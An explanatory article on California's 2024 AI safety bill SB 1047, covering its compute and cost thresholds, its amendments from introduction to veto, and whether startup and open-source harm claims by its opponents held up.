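# Startup and open-source harm claims in the fight over California's SB 1047

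## What was SB 1047, and who opposed it?

SB 1047 was a 2024 California bill on the safety of the most expensive artificial intelligence models. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced it in February as the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act. The legislature passed it in August. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later, objecting that it covered only the largest models.

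SB 1047 would have required companies training very large models to plan for catastrophic misuse, test for it before release and answer to the state's Attorney General if they failed. Wiener called the bill a light-touch measure that wrote the big AI companies' existing voluntary promises into law. Much of Silicon Valley thought it would badly damage the state's technology industry, and many opponents argued that startups and open-source developers would suffer most.

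### Models, weights and computing power

A language model such as the one behind ChatGPT is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input, such as a question, into an output. Developers set the weights through training. They run text through the model, measure how badly it predicted what came next, adjust every weight slightly to improve the prediction, and repeat this an enormous number of times. Engineers measure the size of a training run by counting its arithmetic operations, called floating-point operations, or FLOPs.

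The main threshold in SB 1047 was 10^26 FLOP. The bill's definition of a large computing cluster starts at a theoretical speed of 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running continuously at that speed would take about eleven and a half days to reach the threshold. Real machines run below their theoretical speed, so they would take longer.

Anyone with a copy of the weights can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on additional data such as legal contracts or medical notes. This usually costs a tiny fraction of the original training. Whether outsiders can do it freely depends on how the developer releases the model. Some companies keep the weights on their own computers and sell access. Others publish them for anyone to download and modify, and cannot recall the copies. Publishing the weights is properly called open-weight release, though most people in the SB 1047 debate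 said "open source". Meta's Llama was the best-known American example. By the summer of 2024 users had downloaded it more than 300 million times, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill*, and startups relied on free software of this kind to hold down costs.

SB 1047 used the amount of computing as a proxy for a model's danger, partly because several of the bill's duties began before training, when there was no model to test. At that point, a developer would already know roughly how much computing it was about to buy. More computing has also generally produced more capable models, and a high threshold exempts small projects without anyone having to judge them individually. The proxy is imperfect, since a small model trained cleverly may be more dangerous than a large one trained badly. The legislature therefore told a state agency to revise the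 computing thresholds every year, starting no later than 1 January 2027.

### What a developer would have had to do

The enrolled text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), is the final version that both houses passed and sent to the governor. Its duties applied to "covered models", meaning models whose training used more than 10^26 FLOP and more than $100 million of computing at average market prices. Fine-tuning a covered model produced a new covered model only if the fine-tuning itself used at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and cost more than $10 million. The "developer" was whoever did the training or fine-tuning above those thresholds.

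Nearly every duty referred to "critical harm", by which the legislature meant any of the following, if a covered model or a copy of one caused it or materially enabled it:

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon in a way that results in mass casualties;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that a model conducts or gives precise instructions for;
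- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model acting with limited human oversight, where the same conduct by a person would be a serious crime;
- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

The bill did not count harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, or harm from a covered model combined with other software if the model had not materially contributed to the harm.

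Before training began, a developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse and be able to carry out a full shutdown, which meant stopping the training and every copy of the model under the developer's control. Opponents called this ability a "kill switch". The developer also had to write a safety and security protocol that described the tests for critical harm, explained how the tests dealt with later modifications by other people, and stated when the developer would shut the model down. The protocol had to be detailed enough for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed it. The developer had to publish a redacted copy, and the Attorney General could ask for the full one.

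Before releasing a model, the developer had to test whether it was reasonably capable of causing critical harm, keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not release the model or use it for much beyond training and evaluation.

The bill also set duties that lasted as long as the model stayed in use. The developer had to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026, have a senior officer sign an annual statement of compliance, and report safety incidents, such as the theft of a model's weights, to the Attorney General within 72 hours. The bill protected employees, contractors and unpaid advisers working on these risks from retaliation if they took concerns about any dangerous model, covered or not, to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner.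 The Attorney General would have enforced the act through civil lawsuits seeking damages, a court order, or penalties scaled to the cost of the computing.

Other parts of the bill placed no requirements on model developers. Operators of large computing clusters would have had to identify customers who bought enough computing to train a covered model. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models, with one seat for the open-source community, would have approved the state's regulations. A consortium would have designed CalCompute, a public computing cluster that Wiener's office promoted as a help to startups and researchers, though the legislature would still have had to fund it.

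### From introduction to veto

The dates and votes below come from FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), a log of the official actions on the bill.

| Date (2024) | Step | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February | Wiener introduces the bill | |
| 21 May | Senate passes it | 32–1 |
| 2 July | Assembly Judiciary Committee approves it | 9–1 |
| 15 August | Assembly Appropriations Committee approves it with amendments | 11–3 |
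| 28 August | Assembly passes it | 48–16 |
| 29 August | Senate accepts the Assembly's amendments | 30–9 |
| 9 September | Legislature presents it to the governor | |
| 29 September | Newsom vetoes it | |

Sources differ slightly on the last two votes. *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, gives the Assembly vote as 49–15, and the office's follow-up, *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, gives the Senate vote as 29–9. The California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024) lists 48 ayes and 16 noes by name. The gap is probably because members may change or add votes after a roll call, as several did on other bills that day.

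One senator voted against SB 1047 in May and nine voted against it in August, and most of the public fight took place between those two votes. Legislators also amended the bill ten times between March and August, so people arguing about it in May and in September were discussing different versions.

### Who stood where

The loudest opponents were startup investors. Y Combinator, an incubator that funds and coaches early-stage startups, organised a letter against the bill in June. ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation* reported that over 140 companies signed it, while The Markup counted more than 130 founders. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) wrote on 2 August that it was "extremely concerned". It had a financial stake in the matter, since its funds held investments in nearly 100 AI developers. The National Venture Capital Association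 (NVCA), which represents venture capital firms, and Engine, a policy group for startups, also opposed the bill.

Meta, Google and Microsoft also opposed the bill and sent lawmakers long critical letters. Most of the AI companies the bill would have covered, including OpenAI, had major reservations, according to *California's Approach to AI Governance* from CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University. Several eminent researchers opposed the bill too: Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor and former chief AI scientist of Google Cloud; Andrew Ng, who founded the research group Google Brain; and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief scientist.

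In California a bill's "sponsors" are the outside groups that promote it, and SB 1047 had three. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the political arm of a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI. Encode Justice is a youth organisation that campaigns on AI harms. The director of the third sponsor, Economic Security California Action, was Teri Olle, who spoke mainly about holding Big Tech to account. The sponsors' most prominent allies were Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers alive. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI and accused it of breaking its own safety procedures, backed the bill partly for its whistleblower rules.

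Some organisations fitted neither camp well. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, offered to support the bill if legislators made certain amendments. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open models, approved of the aim of making developers accountable. *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (Goldman, 2024) reports his complaint that the drafting overlooked public bodies, charities and research coalitions that also train models.

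### The campaign against the bill

Y Combinator made four main objections in its letter: the bill would hold developers responsible for other people's misuse of their models, its numerical thresholds would soon look arbitrary, its shutdown requirement could amount to a "de facto ban on open-source AI development", and its wording was so vague that judges could interpret it however they liked. A warning that software developers could go to jail spread most widely, and Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California’s AI safety bill* quoted it at length.

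Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) published its own open letter and discussed the bill on its podcast. In the interview for a16z's *SB 1047*, partner Anjney Midha described founders and investors as "blindsided", and the firm promoted the conversation as a guide to what listeners could do about the bill. Wiener answered Y Combinator and a16z in early July with a public letter calling their statements inaccurate and inflammatory.

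The technology trade group Chamber of Progress collected opponents' statements on a web page titled *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*. After the bill passed, a site called *Open Letter* gathered signatures asking Newsom to veto it.

Google's lobbying totals for 2024 overstate what it spent against SB 1047 because they include its spending against journalism bills. Piedmont Exedra's *Tech giants are spending more than ever to shape California politics* (2026) reports that Google spent $10 million that year "to defeat AI regulations and a bill to fund journalism", without separating the two. LAist's *Why no one spent more than Google to lobby California officials* (2024) breaks the spending down. Google reported $10.7 million for July to September, about 41 times its average for the previous two quarters. Of that, $9.75 million went to two associations that ran advertisements against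 the journalism bills, leaving roughly $1 million for everything else on a disclosure that mentions more than 30 bills. Wiener said of Google's lobbying on SB 1047, "It was not a tidal wave of activity," and that most of the company's effort was online. OpenAI hired its first Sacramento lobbyist that spring, according to KQED's *How California Lawmakers' AI Bills Could Set a New Code of Conduct*.

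### Direct and indirect harm

Opponents who said that SB 1047 would hurt startups could mean direct or indirect harm. For a ten-person company that sells software for reading X-rays, built on Meta's Llama, the harm would be direct if the law applied to the company itself, so that its founders had to write a safety protocol, pay an auditor or risk a penalty. The harm would be indirect if the law applied only to Meta, and Meta then decided that publishing the next Llama was too risky. The X-ray company would then lose the free model its product depends on, even though the law didn't apply to it.

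Claims of direct and indirect harm often appeared together. Y Combinator warned that the state might jail software developers, while its warning about open source was mostly about what startups would lose if larger firms stopped publishing models. Andreessen Horowitz described an indirect harm, a "downstream chilling effect" on investment and small business. Meta did too, telling lawmakers that developers would release less if they feared having to answer for every later use of their code. Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of the AI company Databricks, predicted that foreign open models, probably Chinese ones, would overtake American ones within a year of the bill's passage.

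Supporters usually replied that the vast majority of startups would fall outside the bill, because it applied only to models costing more than $100 million. Readers can check that claim against the bill's definitions, but it concerns only the X-ray company's own legal duties. Whether Meta would have kept publishing Llama depended partly on those definitions and partly on how Meta's lawyers and executives would have responded to the bill.

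## How was the bill amended between February and September 2024?

The $100 million figure that supporters relied on entered the bill only in June. Before that, SB 1047 had no cost floor and could cover a cheap model that performed well enough. LegiScan's *CA SB1047* (2024), a log of the bill's progress, shows that eight of the ten rounds of amendments came between 20 March and 3 July. A warning that was fair in April could therefore be wrong by September, and some of the supporters' reassurances became true only between those months.

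The table lists the four points opponents pressed hardest. A "derivative" here is a copy of a covered model, usually a modified one.

| Version (2024) | Models covered | Fine-tuning | Shutdown | Perjury |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 April | Over 10^26 FLOP, or expected to match a 2024 model of that size | Any modified copy was a derivative | All copies on machines in a person's control | Certificates under penalty of perjury |
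| 5 June | Over 10^26 FLOP and over $100 million | No longer a derivative above 25% of the original computing | Copies held by the original developer or a cluster operator, with an exception for open licences | Unchanged |
| 20 June to 3 July | Same, but a regulator could move the FLOP figure from 2027 | 3 × 10^25 FLOP made a new covered model | Training, the model, and derivatives the developer controlled | Kept for compliance certificates |
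| August amendments | Same | $10 million floor added | Court remedies no longer mentioned shutdown or deletion | Removed |
| Enrolled text | Same | At least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and over $10 million | Training, plus models and derivatives the developer controlled | Signed statement of compliance instead |

### The performance clause

The California Legislature's text of 16 April covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. It also covered models trained with enough computing that one could reasonably expect them to perform as well as a 10^26 FLOP model "in 2024" on the benchmarks (standard tests) that developers commonly use.

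The performance clause was meant to keep powerful models within the bill as training became more efficient, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's (2024) staff analysis for the 2 April hearing. Researchers regularly find ways to reach the same performance with less computing, so a fixed computing threshold exempts more capable models every year.

This was also the best early argument that the bill would reach small companies. If the computing needed for a given level of performance halved every year, for example, a developer in 2028 could match a 10^26 FLOP model from 2024 with about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, a sixteenth as much. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had roughly estimated the price of 10^26 FLOP in early 2024 at $70 million. A sixteenth of that is under $5 million, before any fall in chip prices, and plenty of startups can raise that much. No startup was near the threshold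 in April 2024, when the largest existing models had used about 10^25 FLOP, but the fear was about later years, and it was well founded under the bill's text at the time.

Much of the trouble came from the words "in 2024", which fixed the standard while training methods kept improving. According to a footnote in the staff analysis, Wiener had intended and agreed to delete them. Without them, one could have read the clause as comparing a new model with what 10^26 FLOP could achieve at the time, a standard that would rise. The words were still in the bill on 16 April.

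The clause was also vague. A coalition of industry associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce complained of "little to no certainty" about what it meant in practice, and argued that small malicious models could be more dangerous than large responsible ones. The committee's staff conceded that the definition lacked clarity and asked who would decide which benchmarks counted. The Senate passed the bill in May with the clause still in it.

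### The limited duty exemption

Developers of plainly harmless models could claim an exemption, which the bill called a "positive safety determination" until April and a "limited duty exemption" after that. A developer qualified if it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model had a hazardous capability, meaning that someone could use the model to cause a critical harm. It had to leave a margin for safety and account for changes other people might make to the model after training.

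A developer whose model was behind the frontier could claim the exemption if the model scored lower on all the relevant benchmarks than one that was manifestly harmless or already exempt, and had no greater general capability. The imaginary startup of 2028 might well have qualified this way. Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, wrote in *SB 1047 Is Weakened* that such a developer only had to point out that its model was behind. It was harder than that, because the developer also had to take account of all "covered guidance", which included industry best practices that were still forming. It also had to sign a certificate under penalty of perjury, so a careful founder would have wanted a lawyer.

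Opponents objected mainly to the timing of the exemption, which a developer could claim before training, when there was no model to test. The Chamber of Commerce coalition called this a "perpetual catch-22" in which developers had to train a model to show that it was safe, but had to show that it was safe before they could train it. It concluded that the bill prevented companies "from training frontier models altogether".

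That conclusion was wrong, as the Senate Judiciary Committee's staff pointed out. Before training, a developer only had to determine whether it could vouch for the model. If it couldn't, it could still train the model under safeguards, including cybersecurity, a shutdown capability and a written safety and security protocol. The staff expected most developers to take this route. After training, the developer would test the model and could then claim the exemption. The bill forbade training only where an unreasonable risk remained that someone, or the model itself, could use the model's capabilities to cause critical harm.

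Opponents had a point about the early exemption, since developers claiming it had to vouch for a model that did not exist yet. The bill excused honest mistakes if the developer reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it complied with the other duties.

### June: the cost floor

Wiener announced the $100 million floor at a town hall shortly before it was added to the bill. "We're not looking to cover startups," he said there, according to Transformer's *Wiener*. Ari Kagan of Economic Security Project Action told the same audience that the bill was aimed at "an extraordinarily small number of companies spending hundreds of millions of dollars". That fairly described the sponsors' intentions, but the bill's text that day contained no dollar figure for the cost of a model.

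The amendments of 5 June deleted the performance clause and limited covered models to those exceeding both 10^26 FLOP and $100 million of computing at market prices. *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*, from MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, describes the amendments as a response to industry feedback, especially concern that the bill would eventually cover smaller models. They also replaced "reasonably exclude the possibility" with "provide reasonable assurance", and specified that this did not mean full or practical certainty.

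Mowshowitz thought the $100 million floor was a serious loss. The April text would have covered cheaper and cheaper models as methods improved. With the floor, once 10^26 FLOP cost less than $100 million, the amount of computing needed for a model to be covered would instead rise as computing got cheaper. By Clark's estimate, 10^26 FLOP might already have cost less than that. Mowshowitz expected little practical difference, because the leading companies would soon spend far more than $100 million on a model, and argued that nobody could now honestly claim the bill would regulate academics or small businesses. That was right from 5 June onwards for companies that trained their own models from scratch.

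### June: the committee's rewrite

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) then rewrote much of the bill, and the new text appeared on 20 June. Its staff quoted the Chamber of Commerce's catch-22 argument and, unlike the Senate's staff, accepted it. The committee therefore abolished the limited duty exemption. It also reasoned that if the bill treated models above a certain size as risky, exempting some of them altogether made little sense. The change removed a provision that opponents had attacked, but it also meant that no developer above the threshold could claim the exemption. Startups that trained their own models no longer needed it, because the dollar floor already excluded them from the bill.

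Wiener accepted the committee's changes at the hearing on 18 June, according to the transcript published by CalMatters, a nonprofit news organisation. One change required developers to "consider" applicable guidance instead of implementing all "covered guidance", a duty industry had called unworkable.

The committee also gave new powers to the Frontier Model Division, the state regulator that the bill would have created. The Division was already going to review developers' certificates, write safety guidance, advise the Attorney General and charge fees to cover its costs. From 2027 it would also update the FLOP thresholds every year. The committee wanted it to be able to move them in either direction, because a 10^25 FLOP model might one day prove dangerous and a 10^26 FLOP model might prove harmless. Only the legislature could change the $100 million floor, so the Division could not have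 extended the bill to a startup that trained its own model from scratch for $20 million. But until August the bill set no minimum cost for fine-tuning, so the Division could in principle have extended it to a startup that spent $20 million fine-tuning a covered model.

The idea of mandatory audits came from the bill's supporters. In the spring, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, told senators that big technology companies "should not be grading their own homework". The Senate Judiciary Committee's staff suggested that Wiener consider independent audits, and the Assembly committee later amended the bill to require them from 1 January 2028.

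### August: Anthropic's letter and the response

In late July, Anthropic, which would have had to comply with the bill, still did not support it as written. Anthropic (2024) wrote to Buffy Wicks, chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, on 23 July requesting a long list of amendments. The company had already used its own voluntary protocol for two product launches and thought having one was a reasonable burden for any company able to train a covered model. It objected to the state deciding what belonged in the protocol, and to large penalties where no harm had occurred, because nobody yet knew which safety practices worked best.

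Anthropic proposed requiring companies to publish their protocols and be honest about them, without otherwise regulating the content. If a catastrophe happened, the quality of the protocol would help decide whether the developer was liable. Anthropic also wrote that the Frontier Model Division would have such wide latitude that it might harm "the startup ecosystem or independent developers". The claim of direct harm was weak for startups training models from scratch, because the Division could not change the $100 million floor. It had some basis for startups that fine-tuned covered models, because the Division could have lowered the fine-tuning threshold from 2027 and no dollar floor yet protected them. Indirect harm was also plausible, because the Division's guidance would have influenced how large companies released their models.

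Many of the amendments the Appropriations Committee adopted on 15 August match Anthropic's requests, though other companies and open-source developers had asked for some of the same changes.

| Anthropic's request, 23 July | Enrolled text |
|---|---|
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Done, with some functions moved to the Government Operations Agency |
| Let the agency only raise the FLOP threshold | Agency could move it either way |
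| Make the protocol's quality a factor in judging reasonable care | Done |
| Drop the pricing rules | Done |
| Drop the perjury wording | Done |
| Stop requiring full test details before training | Done; developers recorded them before release |
| Fine-tuning floor of $10 million or 10% of the original cost, whichever is greater | $10 million, with no 10% test |
| Almost no enforcement before harm | Penalties narrowed, but court orders still possible |
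| Drop customer checks by computing clusters | Kept |
| 15 days to report a safety incident | Still 72 hours |

Nathan Calvin, senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, gave the sponsors' reasons for the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. The amendments removed the Division because stakeholders had worried about "excessive institutional overhead". They moved its three most important jobs (updating the thresholds, issuing guidance and regulating auditors) to the existing Government Operations Agency. They kept the Board of Frontier Models, which the Assembly committee had added in June to supervise the Division.

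The change from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care" affected almost every duty in the bill. Reasonable assurance roughly depends on what a developer can show, so a developer that tried hard may still fall short if its tests don't support confidence that a model is safe enough. Under reasonable care, the developer's conduct is compared with what a reasonable person would have done in its place. Calvin argued that models can behave unexpectedly, that nobody can foresee every harm, and that reasonable care is the most common standard in existing tort law, the law of civil wrongs.

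The California Legislature's enrolled text also listed what courts should consider in applying the standard: the quality of the developer's protocol, whether the developer had followed it, how it compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. The April version had directed the Frontier Model Division to include a similar list in model jury instructions. The August text put the list in the proposed law itself, so developers could see it in advance.

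The amendments limited civil penalties to violations that caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or that posed an imminent risk to public safety. Previously, the Attorney General could seek them for violations that had caused no harm.

The pricing rules had little to do with catastrophes. They required operators of large computing clusters and developers that sold access to covered models to publish uniform price schedules. A cluster operator could give free or discounted access to public bodies, academic institutions and noncommercial researchers, but the exception did not mention startups. Startups often depend on discounted cloud computing, so the rules could have cost them money even if the bill did not regulate them. Startups and larger companies both complained, according to Calvin, and the sponsors dropped the rules in response.

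Anthropic (2024) wrote again on 21 August, this time to Newsom. It judged the new bill "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill" and thought, though it was not certain, that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs". It said compliance was feasible for companies like itself and that the bill largely exempted smaller ones. It did not ask Newsom to sign. It also partly blamed the bill's proponents for the opposition, saying they had "underrated" the need to avoid collateral damage until very late in the process.

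Other critics changed their positions less. The House Science Committee Democrats (2024) wrote to Newsom opposing the bill on 15 August, the day the committee amended it. Four days later they told the Assembly's speaker that the changes had added "flexibility and clarity" but that "substantial problems" remained. Anthropic's view seems to have hardened later. When it endorsed Wiener's next AI bill, SB 53, in 2025, it referred to the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts". That phrase fits the July text better than the one that reached Newsom, which let developers decide most of a protocol's content.

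### Where the bill became stricter

The June committee version would have required audits from 2028, and the enrolled text moved that date up to 1 January 2026. The enrolled text was lighter in one respect, because it required a yearly audit whose recommendations the developer could decline, whereas the June version required a certificate from an accredited auditor before a developer could release a model. The agency would write binding rules for auditors, but it had until 1 January 2027 to do so, so the first year's audits might have taken place without them.

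The August amendments would also have required developers to publish redacted copies of their protocols and audit reports, which they would previously have sent to the Frontier Model Division. Anthropic had asked for published protocols.

Some amendments broadened the definition of harm. In April a capability counted as hazardous only if the harm would be significantly more difficult to cause without a covered model. The Assembly committee thought this test was too generous to developers, because the maker of a robot that went on a stabbing spree might escape liability on the ground that anyone can pick up a knife. It replaced the test with a narrower exclusion for publicly accessible information. In August the sponsors limited that exclusion to information that an ordinary person could reasonably find, so it would not cover an AI system that assembled a bioweapon recipe from obscure but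 public virology papers. However, the August text also narrowed the definition of harm by requiring that the model had "materially" enabled it.

The amendments narrowed the grounds for penalties but widened those for court orders. The April text let courts order a developer to stop or delete a model only in response to harm or an imminent threat, while allowing penalties without either. The enrolled text limited penalties to cases of harm or imminent risk but set no such condition for injunctions. Calvin responded that California courts already grant injunctions only against a threat of irreparable injury. Anthropic still considered the Attorney General's power here "a vector for overreach".

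The amendments also expanded whistleblower protection, the only part of the enrolled text that placed a duty on some small companies that had never trained a model. In April the bill had protected employees who reported that their own company was breaking its rules. The enrolled text also protected employees who reported any dangerous model, and it barred covered developers and their contractors and subcontractors from silencing or punishing them. Anthropic had complained in July that "any contractor or subcontractor" seemed to include everyone from data labellers to food vendors. The August amendments no longer required contractors to run their own whistleblower programmes, but they kept the ban on retaliation. Wiener had said in June that the bill left startups free to innovate "without any new burdens", which was not quite true for startups that did contract work for a company like OpenAI,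 because the ban applied to them.

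## Could a startup training its own model have been covered?

SB 1047 would have applied to a startup that trained a model from scratch only if the training used more than 10^26 FLOP and the computing cost more than $100 million at market prices. In the summer of 2024, Wiener and Andreessen Horowitz argued in public letters about whether startups could meet both conditions.

In his letter *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (1 July 2024), Wiener described the covered companies as "only large labs, not startups". He repeated several times that the bill did not apply to startups, and pointed out that nobody had yet released a model trained on 10^26 FLOP.

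Andreessen Horowitz (2024) replied on 2 August that the $100 million floor was "largely meaningless" because "even early-stage AI startups have training costs that routinely exceed this threshold". The firm also called it a "virtual certainty" that the bill would soon cover a large number of startups as computing grew. The firm was writing about the July text, but the August amendments left both tests for newly trained models unchanged in the version that passed.

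### What the cost test measured

Wiener's claim went further than the bill, which had no exemption for startups and did not define the word. Under the enrolled text, any nongovernmental person or organisation that trained a covered model could be a developer, whatever its age, headcount or revenue. A two-year-old company that could afford enough computing would have had the same duties as Google. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection addressed this gap in 2025 by adding a revenue test to Wiener's next AI bill "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups".

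Andreessen Horowitz supported its claim about training costs by noting that many AI startups, including several it had funded, had received well over $100 million from investors. This was weak evidence because the bill's coverage depended on the computing used to train one model, not on how much a company had raised. That measure excluded salaries, data purchases, the cost of serving customers, and experiments that never became part of the model.

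Experiments use a lot of computing. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes a researcher who says the big AI companies are "throwing a lot of total compute at experiments" to find the best training recipes. Small companies do this too. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), a research update from a startup that trains its own coding models, describes training three models of different sizes to evaluate each change to its method. The company trains at a tenth of full size every few weeks and at full size every few months. A company working this way could spend $100 million on computing in a few years without any one run coming near the threshold.

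By 2024, the best-funded startups had raised far more than their models cost to train. Anthropic had raised billions of dollars when it released Claude 3.5 Sonnet that June. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the training cost at "a few $10M's", a figure cited by the AI research institute Epoch AI in its list of large models. If even Anthropic's newest model cost well under $100 million, early-stage startups were not routinely spending more than that on training.

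The cost test valued computing at "average market prices" at the start of training, rather than at what the company paid. A startup that paid a cloud provider $60 million for computing worth $110 million at market prices would have exceeded the cost floor. The floor would also have risen with inflation from 2026, by about $3 million a year at 3% inflation.

### Where the dollar floor starts to matter

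At $1 per 10^18 FLOP, a training run of 10^26 FLOP costs exactly $100 million. At that price or higher, every run above 10^26 FLOP also costs more than $100 million, so the bill's dollar floor exempts nobody. If computing costs less, a run can exceed 10^26 FLOP and still cost too little for the bill to cover.

Companies usually rent chips by the hour, so the price per operation depends on the rent and the chip's speed. Nvidia's H100, the standard training chip of 2024, does roughly 4 × 10^14 operations per second at 40% of its theoretical speed, or 1.44 × 10^18 per hour. A training run of 10^26 FLOP would therefore take about 69 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, the run would cost about $139 million, and the bill would have covered the model. At any rent below about $1.44 an hour, the cost would fall under the bill's $100 million threshold and the model would not have been covered.

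| Price per 10^18 FLOP | Cost of 10^26 FLOP | Smallest run the bill would cover |
|---|---|---|
| $2.45 | $245 million | 10^26 FLOP |
| $1.39 (H100 at $2 an hour) | $139 million | 10^26 FLOP |
| $1.00 | $100 million | 10^26 FLOP |
| $0.70 | $70 million | 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP |
| $0.50 | $50 million | 2 × 10^26 FLOP |
| $0.25 | $25 million | 4 × 10^26 FLOP |

Jack Clark's estimate matches the $0.70 row. If it was right, the dollar floor was the stricter of the two tests from the day it entered the bill.

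The top row uses a figure from September 2026, when Magic reported that a run of 1.63 × 10^24 FLOP on Nvidia's newer GB200 systems cost about $4 million, or $2.45 per 10^18 FLOP. At that price, 10^26 FLOP would cost about $245 million, and the dollar floor would exempt nobody. Magic's figure probably overstates the market price per operation. Its count leaves out some operations, its dollar figure is rounded, and a small company may use its chips less efficiently than a large one.

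Chip speed gives another way to estimate the cost. Each graphics processor in a GB200 has a theoretical speed of about 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic commonly used for training. At 40% of that speed, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 28 million chip-hours, and it is exempt only if the average rent is below $3.60 an hour. The bill did not define "average market prices" as either the rate for a single hour or the rate for a long reservation, which is usually much cheaper. The developer made the estimate, which had to be reasonable. A company just above 10^26 FLOP would therefore have had room to argue that it was exempt, but a company at 5 × 10^26 FLOP would not, because the rent would have to be below about 72 cents an hour.

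### Did the threshold shift towards startups?

SB 1047 would probably have covered no existing models in August 2024. Andreessen Horowitz wrote that at least three already exceeded the bill's threshold, up from none 16 months earlier, and that the number of covered models would probably at least triple within a year. It named Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, and thought GPT-4 probably exceeded the threshold too. But the firm used the threshold of 3 × 10^25 FLOP, which applied only to fine-tuning a model that was already covered. The companies had trained all three models from scratch, for which the threshold was 10^26 FLOP, and none reached it. Epoch AI estimates that Gemini 1.0 Ultra used 5 × 10^25 FLOP and Llama 3.1 405B 3.8 × 10^25. Its estimate for GPT-4, 2.1 × 10^25, is below even the fine-tuning threshold.

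The firm also noted that fewer than 10 models had used more than 10^23 FLOP, a thousandth of the bill's threshold, in 2021, compared with more than 40 in 2023. According to Epoch AI, the first models above 10^23 FLOP were two versions of DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo, published in 2017. The growth from 2021 to 2023 showed that the field was expanding quickly, but not how many companies would soon spend $100 million on a training run.

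The letter then cited Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years at little extra cost. This gets the effect backwards, because cheaper computing takes models out of the bill. If the price was $1.39 per 10^18 FLOP in 2024 and halved every two years, a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $69 million in 2026 and would be exempt. By 2028, a developer would need about 2.9 × 10^26 FLOP to reach the bill's cost floor. A startup that spent $50 million on a run would stay outside the bill however much computing that bought.

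Andreessen Horowitz compared the bill to the American export controls of the 1990s on "supercomputers", which would have applied to today's smartphones. Those controls were based on a machine's operations per second, so ordinary computers eventually crossed the threshold. A bill with only a FLOP threshold would have aged the same way, and SB 1047 included a dollar floor to prevent that.

Rising budgets, however, do push more companies past a fixed dollar threshold. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) found that investment in the computing cluster behind the largest training run had grown about threefold a year, and the computing used in that run about 4.6-fold. Spending was therefore rising much faster than hardware was getting cheaper. A startup that spent $10 million on a run in 2024 and tripled its spending every year would pass $100 million in 2027.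 Andreessen Horowitz was right that the number of covered models would grow, but its argument would have been stronger if it had relied on budgets.

### Who has trained above 10^26 FLOP?

The first model that Epoch AI estimated to be above 10^26 FLOP was Grok-3, which Elon Musk's xAI released in February 2025, less than five months after the veto. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 models above 10^25 FLOP and estimated that only two of them exceeded 10^26. Its estimate for the second, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, was speculative, with a likely range from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 FLOP. It had no numerical estimate for several others, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3. The largest training run Epoch AI knows of is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

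These numbers are approximate, because most leading companies do not publish how much computing they use. Epoch AI's estimates of computing from a model's test scores are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch AI labels a record "speculative" if the true figure could be up to 30 times larger or smaller. The law firm WilmerHale noted in *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB-53)* (2025) that few companies had publicly disclosed passing 10^26 FLOP, and expected more to do so within a year.

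By late 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have almost certainly passed the 10^26 FLOP threshold, and Meta probably has too. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity at the end of 2025 was equivalent to about 1.7 million H100 chips. By the earlier arithmetic, that many chips could do 10^26 FLOP in under two days, though OpenAI uses much of its capacity to serve customers and run experiments.

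Very few companies are therefore known or likely to have passed the threshold. Whether any of them is a startup depends on how the word is defined. xAI was less than two years old when it released Grok-3, and OpenAI and Anthropic grew on private investment. Andreessen Horowitz used the word broadly. When it argued that even well-funded AI startups have little money left for lawyers, it cited an article about why OpenAI might lose $5 billion in a year. If OpenAI is a startup, the bill would have covered startups and Wiener was wrong. But most of the founders who worried about the bill in 2024 ran much smaller companies.

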